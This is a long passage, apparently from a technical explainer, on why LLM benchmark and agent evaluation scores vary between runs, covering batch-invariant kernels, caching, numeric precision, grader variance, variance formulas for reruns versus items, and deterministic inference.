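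The order of additions depends on other users' requests because a server groups the requests it receives into a batch and processes them together. The small programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, adapt to the size of the batch. In a large batch, each core has enough work to compute whole sums by itself. In a small batch, some cores would be idle, so a kernel may split each sum into parts, give the parts to different cores and add the partial sums at the end. Each method gives the same result every time, but the two methods round differently. Most standard kernels are not batch-invariant, which means that the result for one request can depend on the rest of the batch.

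Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which evaluators using a commercial service cannot see. A rerun at a quieter hour may therefore add the same numbers in a different order. The text usually stays the same because the most probable token leads by a wide margin, but sometimes two tokens are close. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore chose "know" in the first run and "have" in the second. From then on, the model was continuing a different text in each run, and such differences can grow.

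Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model gave 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the 103rd token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the lab switched to batch-invariant kernels, whose results do not depend on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, which is strong evidence that batch size caused the differences. The lab did not grade the answers, so the experiment does not show how much a score would vary.

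Most serving programs keep intermediate results for text they have already processed and reuse them when a new request begins with the same text. This prefix caching, like server load, is a hidden condition that can change how a kernel divides its sums. For example, a kernel that works in blocks of 32 tokens needs four blocks for 128 tokens. If 80 of those tokens are in the cache and the kernel handles them separately from the 48 new ones, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones.

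*Same Request, Different Answer* (Patodiya, 2026) tested caching on 80 multi-step agent tasks, sending one request at a time to rule out batch-size effects. Turning the cache on changed the agent's course in 36.2% of tasks with 16-bit model weights and 75.0% with weights compressed to four bits. With the cache off, repeated runs were identical in all 800 comparisons. Runs with the cache on were also identical if Patodiya first restored the cache to the same state. But requests do not specify that state and servers do not reset it by default, so an evaluator who reruns a test normally starts from a different cache.

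### The cost of identical outputs

Batch-invariant kernels use the same order of additions for every batch size, so they can't switch to the fastest method for each size. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab, a smaller model took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each on vLLM, an open-source serving program. It took 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved kernel.

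vLLM and a similar program, SGLang, have since adopted the approach, but it suits shared servers badly. In a test described in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request for deterministic output forced the whole batch through the slower kernels and cut the server's throughput by 56%. This may be why developers have mostly kept the mode for debugging.

Newer methods slow the model down much less. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the standard kernels and fixes the shape of the batch. This added 5.4% to 6.9% to the running time, while vLLM's batch-invariant mode more than doubled it. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) observe that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that outputs vary because the server chooses a different kernel for each batch. They fix that choice in advance and tune it to the expected traffic. Their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard settings,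 compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang. Evaluators who run open-weight models themselves can therefore get identical outputs with little slowdown, but those who test a proprietary model through its developer's service generally can't, because they don't control the server.

Xin and colleagues note that the guarantee of matching outputs holds only within one deployment, meaning the same model, settings, type of GPU and number of GPUs. A repeatable answer is also not necessarily a typical one. If a model would pass a question under half of all possible batch sizes, a deterministic server will report the same pass, or the same failure, every time, and the evaluator can't tell from reruns how often the model would pass at other batch sizes.

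### How far rounding moves a score

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on benchmark scores by running four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters at temperature 0. They used 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs at once, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. Two of the models, both derived from DeepSeek-R1, reason at length before answering, and the other two answer more directly. The researchers repeated the runs in three number formats. BF16 stores 7 binary digits of each number's fraction, FP16 stores 10, and FP32 stores 23. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points, on two mathematics benchmarks.

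| Model | AIME'24, FP32 | AIME'24, FP16 | AIME'24, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 | MATH500, FP16 | MATH500, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0 | 5.74 | 9.15 | 0.12 | 1.12 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0 | 6.00 | 4.60 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 1.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0 | 0 | 1.71 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 | 1.30 | 1.92 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.94 |

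The variation almost disappears in FP32, which supports the view that rounding causes it. The largest standard deviation, 9.15 points, comes from AIME'24, a 30-problem mathematics contest for high-school students, where one answer moves the score by 3.33 points. If the answers were independent, the standard deviation would average at most 9.1 points, and it would reach that only if the model had a 50% chance of solving each problem. This model surely solves some problems every time and fails others every time, so 9.15 is probably an overestimate from a small sample, unless some configurations shifted many answers together. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's scores had a standard deviation of about one point.

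In metrological terms, these figures describe reproducibility rather than repeatability, because the hardware changed as well as the batch size. Yuan and colleagues also report that when only the batch size changed, the same model's AIME'24 scores in BF16 had a standard deviation of between 3.3 and 13.5 points, depending on the GPUs. Each standard deviation comes from only three scores, so the differences between them mean little, but the results do show that changing the batch size alone can change the score.

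Models that reason at length vary more because they write more, and Yuan and colleagues found that these models' two most probable next tokens are often nearly tied. In BF16, the text of more than 90% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's answers on MATH500 differed between configurations, and the first difference came at about the 65th token on average. In FP32, only a few percent differed, and the first difference came after more than 1,800 tokens on average, leaving less text for it to affect.

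Batch-invariant kernels make the rounding errors the same in every run, while FP32 lets them vary but makes them so small that they rarely change which token ranks highest. FP32 therefore also helps when the hardware changes, but it doesn't guarantee identical results. It roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. LayerCast, a compromise by Yuan and colleagues, stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation. It was nearly as stable as full FP32 and used 34% less memory.

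Averaging over several random runs is an alternative to greedy decoding. In a second experiment, Yuan and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7 and compared averages across six configurations. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24 in BF16, the standard deviation of the averages was 1.7 points with 16 runs per configuration and 0.4 with 64. They attribute this variation largely to limited precision, which seems doubtful. The random draws probably caused much of it, because the standard deviation in FP32 was still 1.2 points with 16 runs and 0.7 with 64, though it had been zero under greedy decoding.

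### Agents diverge early

Small differences between runs have more opportunity to grow when a model works as an agent, because each action changes what it reads next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) studied this in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, using SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software faults. They combined three open models with two scaffolds and ran each pair at temperature 0 and at the temperature the model's developer recommends. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on every task, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

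Across ten runs, the gap between the best and worst scores was 2.2 percentage points for the steadiest combination of model, scaffold and temperature, and 6.0 for the least steady. Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym scaffold at a temperature of 0.6 scored between 21.4% and 26.4%. Since researchers usually run an agent once and publish the result, an improvement of two or three points may be due to chance. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend running each agent several times, with the number of runs depending on the size of the difference the evaluator wants to detect.

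Setting the temperature to 0 did not make scores more repeatable. For every pair of model and scaffold, the standard deviation was at least as large as at the recommended temperature. Temperature 0 could also lower the score. DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for programming, solved 31.4% of the tasks in a simple scaffold at a temperature of 1.0 but 20.4% at 0. An evaluator who chose temperature 0 for repeatability would have underestimated this model by 11 points. For Devstral-2, the strongest of the three models, the choice of temperature made no significant difference.

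Runs of the same agent typically diverge within the first 1% of their length. For DeepSWE-preview in the simple scaffold, half of all pairs of runs had diverged by the fifth token at temperature 1.0, and by the 56th at temperature 0 (greedy decoding). Greedy decoding delayed divergence, but agents write so many tokens that the delay made little difference.

One task was to add a method to part of Django, a program for building websites. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. The first then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the second with "Let me check the Django source code". In the first run, the agent searched a single file, inserted the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task. Neither sentence was a mistake, so the failure is weak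 evidence of whether the model can solve this task.

### pass@k and pass^k

A single average does not distinguish an agent that always solves half of the tasks from one that has an even chance on every task. Bjarnason and colleagues therefore report two further measures. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. For k = 1, both equal the ordinary average score. If an agent has solved a task c times in m runs, the estimates for that task are

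pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs out of a, and is zero when b is larger than a. The evaluator then averages over all tasks. If the agent solved a task in 5 of 10 runs, there are 252 ways to choose five of the 10 runs. One of these selections is all failures and one is all successes, so pass@5 is 99.6% and pass^5 is 0.4%.

DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. In five attempts, it can therefore be expected to solve 15.5% of the tasks every time, fail 47.1% every time and get mixed results on the other 37.4%. If it had the same 34.4% chance on every task, its pass@5 would be 88% and its pass^5 about 0.5%. The agent's results thus depend heavily on chance for some tasks and very little for others. Devstral-2 in the simple scaffold was more consistent, with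 a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

The right measure depends on the purpose. A programmer with reliable tests can let an agent try five times and keep a version that passes, so pass@5 fits that use. Someone assessing misuse may also prefer pass@5, since an attacker can try again. A company that lets an agent handle customers' orders unsupervised needs the agent to succeed every time, so pass^5 is closer to what it needs to measure.

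### Codeforces ratings

Some scales make variation between runs look larger than a percentage would. Codeforces, a website that holds programming contests, rates participants with a version of the Elo system from chess. If one participant's rating is D points higher than another's, the chance of finishing ahead is

P = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Elo Lies*, ran five models three times on the same eight contests. For each contest, they worked out where the model would have placed among the human participants and converted that place to a rating. MiniMax-M2's mean rating was 1,832 in the first run, 1,503 in the second and 1,483 in the third. Under the Elo formula, a participant with the first rating would finish ahead of one with the third 88% of the time.

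Scores vary because the models solve different problems in different runs. In one contest of the hardest division, DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem in one run and none in another, and its rating for that contest differed by 1,348 points. When most participants solve few problems, one solution can move a model ahead of many of them. Kimi K2 varied less, with a mean rating that stayed between 1,919 and 1,948, but three runs are too few to establish that it is generally more stable.

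### Variation from the grader

When a language model does the grading, its grades can vary for the same reasons that the answers do. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) ran LiveMCPBench, a test of how well agents use software tools, 23 times with the same agent and settings. The agent passed between 57.9% and 76.8% of the 95 tasks in each run, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

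LiveMCPBench's default grader adds variation in two steps. For each task, a language model writes a new list of criteria, and the grader then uses that list to judge what the agent did, so it may judge the same behavior by different standards in different runs. But the agent's behavior also changed from run to run, so the 18.9-point spread reflects variation in the whole procedure. Vaghasiya and colleagues point out that isolating the grader's share would require grading the same recorded runs repeatedly.

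Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, did this kind of experiment on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge model compares two systems' answers to 500 prompts. The answers, from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, were the same in every run. A fixed version of GPT-4.1 judged each pair at temperature 0, twice per run with the order of the answers reversed, and the average of the two verdicts decided whether the prompt was a win, a loss or a tie. Three runs with the default instructions gave GPT-4.1 mini scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100. On average, the outcome of 21.2% of the prompts changed between runs.

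Most of these changes were into or out of a tie, and only 2.0% of prompts switched from one winner to the other. Yorke also chose two nearly level systems, so close calls were more common than in most comparisons. When instructed to give its verdict without reasoning, the judge changed only 2.0% to 7.0% of outcomes in a rerun, perhaps because a judge that writes less has fewer chances to diverge. But those instructions also produced far more ties, 43.5% instead of 18.5% under Arena-Hard's own criteria, and the experiment provides no evidence that they made the judge more accurate.

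Stability also differs between judge models. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four models grade the same answers ten times at temperature 0. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on Arena-Hard between runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%, depending on the benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% overall, but about 40% on the prompts where its verdict changed at least once. All four models ran on one company's cloud platform, and Ayyagari did not try to separate the possible causes, so the differences may come partly from how the platform serves each model.

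### How a stable average hides unstable items

Average scores vary less between runs than results on individual prompts because changes in opposite directions cancel. Between Yorke's first two runs, the outcome changed on 105 prompts. Of these changes, 56 favored GPT-4.1 mini and 49 favored o3-mini, a net change of seven. If each change were equally likely to favor either model, a net change of about ten would be typical.

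The same thing happens with passes and failures. Let pᵢ be a system's chance of passing item i, and suppose that luck on one item has nothing to do with luck on another. On a test of N items, the rerun variance, meaning the variance of the score across repeated runs of the same system on the same items, is then

(1/N²) × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The expected share of items whose result changes between two runs is

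(2/N) × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

If a system always passes 200 items on a 500-item test, always fails another 200 and has an even chance on each of the remaining 100, its results on about 50 items, a tenth of the test, will differ between any two runs. Yet the standard deviation of the score is only √25/500, or one percentage point. With four times as many items of each kind, the standard deviation would fall to half a point, but results would still differ on about a tenth of the items.

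Xin and colleagues found that changes in individual answers largely cancelled out when they varied only the load on a standard server. They gave Qwen3-30B-A3B the 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems of GSM8K three times at temperature 0, sending 8 requests at once, then 64, then all 1,319. The model's text changed on 790 problems and its final answer on 33, but the number of correct answers differed by no more than four between runs, and accuracy stayed close to 94%. Patodiya likewise found that caching changed the outcomes of individual tasks without shifting overall accuracy.

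Changes in item scores between runs do not cancel out when a common cause pushes many items in the same direction. At LiveMCPBench's average score of 69.4%, 95 independent tasks could produce a standard deviation across runs of at most 4.7 points, but the observed value was 5.4. With 23 runs, the excess may be chance, or some runs may have been harder or easier throughout, for instance because a tool was slow that day.

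Even a one-point change can matter when models have similar scores. When Yorke placed the three Arena-Hard runs in a ranking of 28 models, GPT-4.1 mini came 11th, 7th and 11th. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, Ayyagari found the same leading models in all ten runs, but with the Claude Sonnet judges the top three or top five changed in about half of the comparisons between runs. A stable total score also does not make individual results reliable. Those results matter to a developer training a new model on a judge's verdicts, or to a safety team checking whether a model can complete one particular dangerous task.

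## How many reruns does a score need?

Averaging more reruns reduces the error from run-to-run variation, as far as the budget allows. Whether the extra runs are worth the money depends on what the score is used to claim. If the claim covers only the tasks in the test, each extra run makes the score more precise. If it covers similar tasks in general, the choice of tasks adds an error that reruns can't reduce, and after a few runs that error is usually the larger one.

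### The variance of a mean score

Suppose an evaluator gives a system n items, K times each, and the system passes item i with probability pᵢ. Its observed pass rate on that item differs from pᵢ by luck, with a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/K. If the items are a random draw from a large pool, pᵢ also varies from item to item. Let B be the variance of pᵢ between items, and let W be the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the variance within an item. The luck of the runs is uncorrelated with the luck of the draw, so the variances add, and the observed pass rate on a randomly drawn item has a variance of B + W/K. Averaging over n independent items divides this by n:

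variance of the mean score = B/n + W/(nK)

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives this result for language models. Adding runs shrinks only the second term, while adding items shrinks both. When every item is scored pass or fail, B + W = m(1 − m), where m is the average pass rate, so an evaluator can calculate B from m and W.

Only W/(nK) matters for a claim about a fixed test, because the items stay the same, but both terms matter for a claim about similar tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls accuracy on the fixed test "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy across similar tasks "generalized accuracy". According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of that work, some pairs of models differed significantly on GPQA-Diamond in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

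The relative sizes of B and W vary from test to test. NIST compares two sets of reasoning questions on which models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about tables, the models were more consistent on each question but differed more between questions. It was the other way round on questions about whether a logical statement is valid, so reruns would help more there.

### A worked example

In the SWE-bench Verified experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent had a mean score of 34.4% on 500 tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The variance between runs is W/n, so

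W = 500 × 0.015² = 0.11

B = 0.344 × 0.656 − 0.11 = 0.11

The standard error in percentage points (the square root of the variance of the mean score) then depends on the number of runs as follows.

| Runs | Standard error for these 500 tasks | Standard error for similar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.5 |

Ten runs cut the error in the score on these tasks by two thirds, but cut the error in estimating the score on similar tasks by only a quarter. More runs would barely reduce the second error any further.

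These figures are rough because they rely on a standard deviation estimated from only ten scores, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.0 to 2.7 points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, recommends estimating W from the results on each item instead, by averaging K/(K − 1) × p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ), where p̂ᵢ is the observed pass rate on item i. In Wang's simulation of 100 items and five runs, the estimate from total scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from items.

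Bjarnason and colleagues' pass@5 and pass^5 allow a rough version of this check. The agent passed some of its five attempts and failed others on 37.4% of tasks, so W must lie between 0.08 and 0.10. The standard deviation between runs should then be 1.3 to 1.4 points, and the lower limit for similar tasks rises to between 1.6 and 1.7. Chance could easily explain the gap from the observed 1.5.

### What repeated running can buy

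Reruns help even less on simpler programming problems. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 recent problems from the programming website LeetCode. Each model attempted every problem five times with each of two prompts, and the programs were graded with LeetCode's own tests.

Unlimited runs would divide the single-run variance for similar problems by 1 + W/B, which Zhou and colleagues call the variance ceiling. Its median across the 14 models with consistent settings was 1.34, with a range of 1.05 to 1.71. Confidence intervals could therefore narrow by at most 14% for the median model and 23% for the model with the highest ceiling. In the worked example the ceiling is about 2, so the interval could narrow by at most about 29%.

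The ceiling is low because most outcomes hardly vary. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on 80% of problems. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3, which is lower than usual in studies of repeated attempts. They warn that the ceiling could be higher at other temperatures or on tests with more problems of medium difficulty.

They also describe the common mistake of treating 99 problems with five runs each as 495 independent results. The resulting interval is about half the correct width for a claim about new problems, and about twice the correct width for a claim about these 99. In simulations, such intervals contained the true average for new problems only 60% to 72% of the time, instead of 95%.

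GPT-4.1-mini scored 59.0% on the 99 problems and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 54.1%. The gap is about three standard errors for this set of problems, so GPT-4.1-mini almost certainly does better on them. But when Zhou and colleagues included the uncertainty from the choice of problems, they could not tell which of the two models was better. The same was true for 11 of the other 14 pairs of models ranked next to each other.

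Whether to buy more runs or more items is partly a question of price. If a new item costs c times as much as one run, the most precise design for a given budget uses

K* = √(c × W/B)

runs per item. For Zhou and colleagues' models, five runs are the best choice when a new problem costs about 88 times as much as one attempt. In the worked example, W and B are about equal, so five runs are best when a new task costs 25 times as much as one attempt. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs, mainly because an evaluator with only one run per item cannot tell W from B.

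### Detecting a two-point difference

Before comparing two agents, an evaluator can calculate how many runs would reveal a difference of a given size. The usual requirement is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level if the difference is real. For a fixed set of tasks, the number of runs per agent is

K = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With σ = 1.5 points and Δ = 2 points, K is 8.8, so each agent needs nine runs. Halving Δ to one point quadruples K, so each agent then needs 36 runs.

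The calculation assumes that both agents have the same, known σ, that runs are independent, and that scores follow a bell curve. Bjarnason and colleagues tested the last assumption for 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature. Eleven passed, but a test on ten scores would detect only large departures from a bell curve. An evaluator who has to estimate σ from the same runs needs about ten runs per agent rather than nine.

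Reruns can fail to be independent without anyone noticing. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) asked models to grade the same answers repeatedly through a gateway that stored earlier responses. At first, the gateway returned the stored response instead of a new one in 99.8% of cases. The graders therefore appeared perfectly consistent until Anand noticed that the responses had the same identifiers.

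Most importantly, the nine runs support a conclusion about these 500 tasks only. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports 52 runs of each configuration on one programming task, an extreme case of the same limit. Those runs are enough to describe the variation on that task in detail, but with n = 1, the B term remains at full size for any claim about other tasks.

### Paired comparisons

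An evaluator who wants to know which agent is better at similar tasks should give both agents the same items and analyze the difference on each one. If the draw happens to include many hard tasks, both scores fall, and much of the effect cancels out. In Miller's formula, the variance of the difference between the two mean scores is

(D + W₁/K + W₂/K)/n

W₁ and W₂ are the within-item variances of the two agents, and D is the variance across items of the difference between the agents' chances of passing. If B is the same for both agents and their chances of passing have correlation r, then D = 2B(1 − r). Pairing reduces D but leaves the variation between runs unchanged.

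For two agents like the one in the worked example, with a correlation of 0.9, nine runs each can detect a difference as small as 2.7 points on similar tasks with 80% power. Unlimited runs would lower this to 1.9 points. With a correlation of 0.5, the smallest detectable difference would be 4.2 points even with unlimited runs. If the correlation is below about 0.89, no number of reruns on 500 tasks can reliably detect a two-point difference, so the evaluator needs more tasks.

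Wang found that models with similar scores tend to pass and fail the same questions, so D is often small. In paired comparisons of models across many benchmarks, the variation between runs was typically larger than the variation from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, two models that each pass about half the problems must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired comparison with one run. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over many runs as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

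Wang therefore recommends averaging over runs, while Zhou and colleagues advise spending the money on new problems. They differ mainly because Wang compares two models, whereas Zhou and colleagues' ceiling applies to a single score. With Zhou and colleagues' median W/B of 0.34 and a correlation of 0.9, unlimited reruns would narrow the interval for a paired difference by about half, compared with 14% for a single score.

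### Clustered items and small samples

The formula assumes that the items are independent draws, but many tests contain clusters of related questions. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong, so the questions provide less information than their number suggests. A clustered standard error allows for this. To calculate it, the evaluator subtracts the mean score from each item's score and adds up the differences within each cluster. The evaluator then squares these cluster totals, adds the squares together, takes the square root and divides by n.

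When Miller applied this to Anthropic models, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, and from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM, which contains 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. SWE-bench Verified also takes many of its tasks from the same few software projects, so the limit of 1.5 points in the worked example is probably too low. For a claim about the fixed test, related questions matter only if something makes them succeed or fail together within a run.

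Small samples need different confidence intervals. The usual 95% interval, the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is reliable only when there are enough items for averages to follow a bell curve. A system that passes all of 20 items has an estimated standard error of zero, so its usual interval would run from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, runs from 84% to 100%. Zhou and colleagues cite a paper by Bowyer and others that advises against the usual method below a few hundred items. In their own simulations with 99 problems, the usual interval was only slightly too narrow. For new problems, nominal 95% intervals contained the true average 93% to 95% of the time.

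A small number of runs causes a similar problem. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, use a prediction interval, which gives the range in which the average of K further runs on the same questions should fall:

mean ± t × s × √(2/K)

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores so far, and t is a multiplier that allows for the uncertainty in s. With three runs, t is 4.3 instead of 1.96. If an evaluator ran the agent from the worked example three times and found s = 1.5, they could predict the average of the next three runs only to within 5.3 points.

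### Generalizability theory

Besides items and runs, error in a score may come from the wording of the prompt and, for open questions, from the grader. Generalizability theory extends the variance formula to any number of such sources. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in educational measurement*, treat it as one of three main theories of measurement error in testing, along with classical test theory and item response theory.

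An analysis has two steps. In the first, called a G-study, the evaluator collects scores for many combinations of items, prompts, graders and runs, and estimates how much variance comes from each source and each interaction between sources. In the second, called a D-study, the evaluator uses these estimates to predict the error of other designs, such as one with more graders and fewer runs. The tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains both steps for language models that grade learners' writing.

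Anand applied the theory to tests in which language models grade the answers. When such a test compares systems, the error variance is

V(si)/nᵢ + V(sg)/n_g + V(sig)/(nᵢ × n_g) + V(r)/(nᵢ × n_g × n_r)

The letters s, i, g and r stand for systems, items, graders and runs, and each n is a number of items, graders or runs. V(sg) measures how much graders disagree about which systems are better. For example, a grader who prefers long answers may score a wordy system higher on every item. Adding graders reduces this term, but adding items or runs does not.

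Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* defines the generalizability coefficient as the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between systems. With a single grader, it cannot exceed V(s)/(V(s) + V(sg)), where V(s) is the variance between systems and V(sg) is the variance from the interaction between systems and graders. Anand estimated this limit with 42 systems, nine graders and three runs. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the limit was 0.60, well below the conventional target of 0.8. Reaching the target with 30 items would have taken 25 graders. Three of the nine graders were weak, outdated or a duplicate. With only the six current graders, the limit was just under 0.80, and five graders were enough to reach the target.

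The limit also depends on the grading method. These graders rated each answer separately on a scale from 0 to 5. When Anand had graders choose the better of two answers instead, the limit rose to 0.986, so one grader was enough. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so each pair needs grading in both orders.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that the best use of a budget differs widely between tests. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, differences between three graders accounted for 44% of the variance, and their disagreements about particular answers for another 17%. Variation between reruns contributed less than 0.5%. Using three prompts and three graders instead of one of each would reduce the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three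 graders and eight runs would reduce it by only about five percentage points more, at 120 times the original cost.

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam scored against an answer key, so graders add no variance. Differences between its questions made up about 80% of the variance. Running every question three times left 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same budget for more questions and prompts.

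Messing's AILuminate figures are for the average safety rating, which matters when an evaluator compares it with a fixed standard. A grader that is equally strict with every system lowers this average but does not change the ranking, so the relevant term for rankings is Anand's V(sg).

### When to stop

An evaluator can keep adding runs until the estimate is precise enough, instead of fixing the number in advance. Blackwell and colleagues suggest stopping once the prediction interval is narrower than a chosen width, perhaps one percentage point. This rule is simple, but two or three runs may agree by chance, and an evaluator who stops at the first narrow interval will tend to stop when they do.

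*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a more elaborate method from the UK AI Security Institute. After each batch of results, a program called optstop updates a statistical model of the system's pass rate and computes a credible interval, a range that contains the true pass rate with a stated probability. It stops testing an item, or a whole task, when the interval is narrow enough. If reaching that width would take too many trials, it stops when more data hardly narrow the interval.

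In nine trials, each with about 200 items and ten planned runs, optstop would have saved 57% to 97% of the work. The scores differed from those of the full runs by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most. At least one estimate was less precise than the target, an interval five points wide. GPT-4o passed about half of the GPQA-Diamond questions and used at most about 810 attempts, which would give an interval more than seven points wide even if all questions were equally hard. This run therefore probably ended under the second rule, because further reruns were no longer helping.

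Stopping early is riskier when successes are rare but important, as in tests of dangerous capabilities. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts, on average, has a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row and about a 5% chance of failing 300 times in a row. When the estimated pass rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the width of the interval by five before checking whether to stop. The lowest pass rate in the nine trials was about 5%, so they did not test this safeguard, but Pilditch examined it separately.

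### The debate over deterministic inference

Evaluators could also avoid reruns by making every run identical. Thinking Machines Lab achieves this with batch-invariant kernels and regards varying outputs as a fault that engineers should fix. When runs are identical, an evaluator who sees a score change after a software update knows that the update caused it, and an auditor can reproduce a recorded failure exactly. Blackwell and colleagues recommend temperature 0 and a fixed random seed because in their tests this usually reduced the variation, so that three runs were nearly always enough for a prediction interval one point wide.

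Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, accept that identical outputs help with debugging and some audits, but oppose making them the standard. They argue that an evaluation should measure the whole distribution of answers a model might give, and that one fixed output per prompt hides this distribution. Suppose 2% of a model's randomly sampled answers to some request contain dangerous instructions. With greedy decoding, the model may refuse every time, but 100 random samples have an 87% chance of including at least one dangerous answer.

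The variance formula also gives a reason to avoid temperature 0. Miller considers a true-or-false test on which a model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. At temperature 0, the model always passes the questions it had more than a 50% chance of answering correctly and always fails the rest. W falls to zero but B rises to 1/4, so the standard error for similar questions is the same as for a single random run, and reruns can no longer reduce it.

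Greedy decoding can also lower or raise the score. It lowered the score of one of Bjarnason and colleagues' agents. If a model's chances of success on individual tasks are spread evenly between one third and 1, greedy decoding raises its average score from 67% with random sampling to 75%.

These objections, however, apply to greedy decoding, which deterministic inference does not require. A server that does its arithmetic identically every time can still sample at temperature 1, using random seeds that the evaluator records. Ten seeds then give ten draws from the model's distribution, and anyone with the same setup can reproduce each of them. This satisfies Thinking Machines Lab's demand for identical outputs and largely meets the criticism by Joshi and colleagues, whose argument is based mostly on greedy decoding and single samples.

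When a model answers a question in a single token, an evaluator may not need to sample at all. Miller recommends using the probability the model assigns to the correct answer as the score, where the service provides it. This removes W, the variance from sampling, without changing the temperature. It does not work for agents or for models that reason before answering, so these still need repeated runs.

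If a product always uses greedy decoding on a deterministic server, its users get the same output each time they send a given prompt. That output is then the right thing to measure, and one run per item is enough for a claim about performance on a fixed set of test items.

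## Does a score hold on other hardware, hosts and agent software?

Averaging many runs gives a precise score for one setup. Another laboratory will have different computers and may use a different host or scaffold. If one of these differences shifts the score by three points, it shifts every rerun equally, so the standard error stays as small as before. Evaluators can find such shifts only by deliberately changing the setup.

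### Memory limits on Terminal-Bench

Each task on Terminal-Bench 2.0 runs in a container, a sealed-off part of a computer with its own share of memory and processing power. The maintainers recommend an amount of each for every task but don't say how strictly to enforce it. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, from February 2026, begins by reporting that the company's scores did not match the official leaderboard and that as many as 6% of its tasks failed because of container errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

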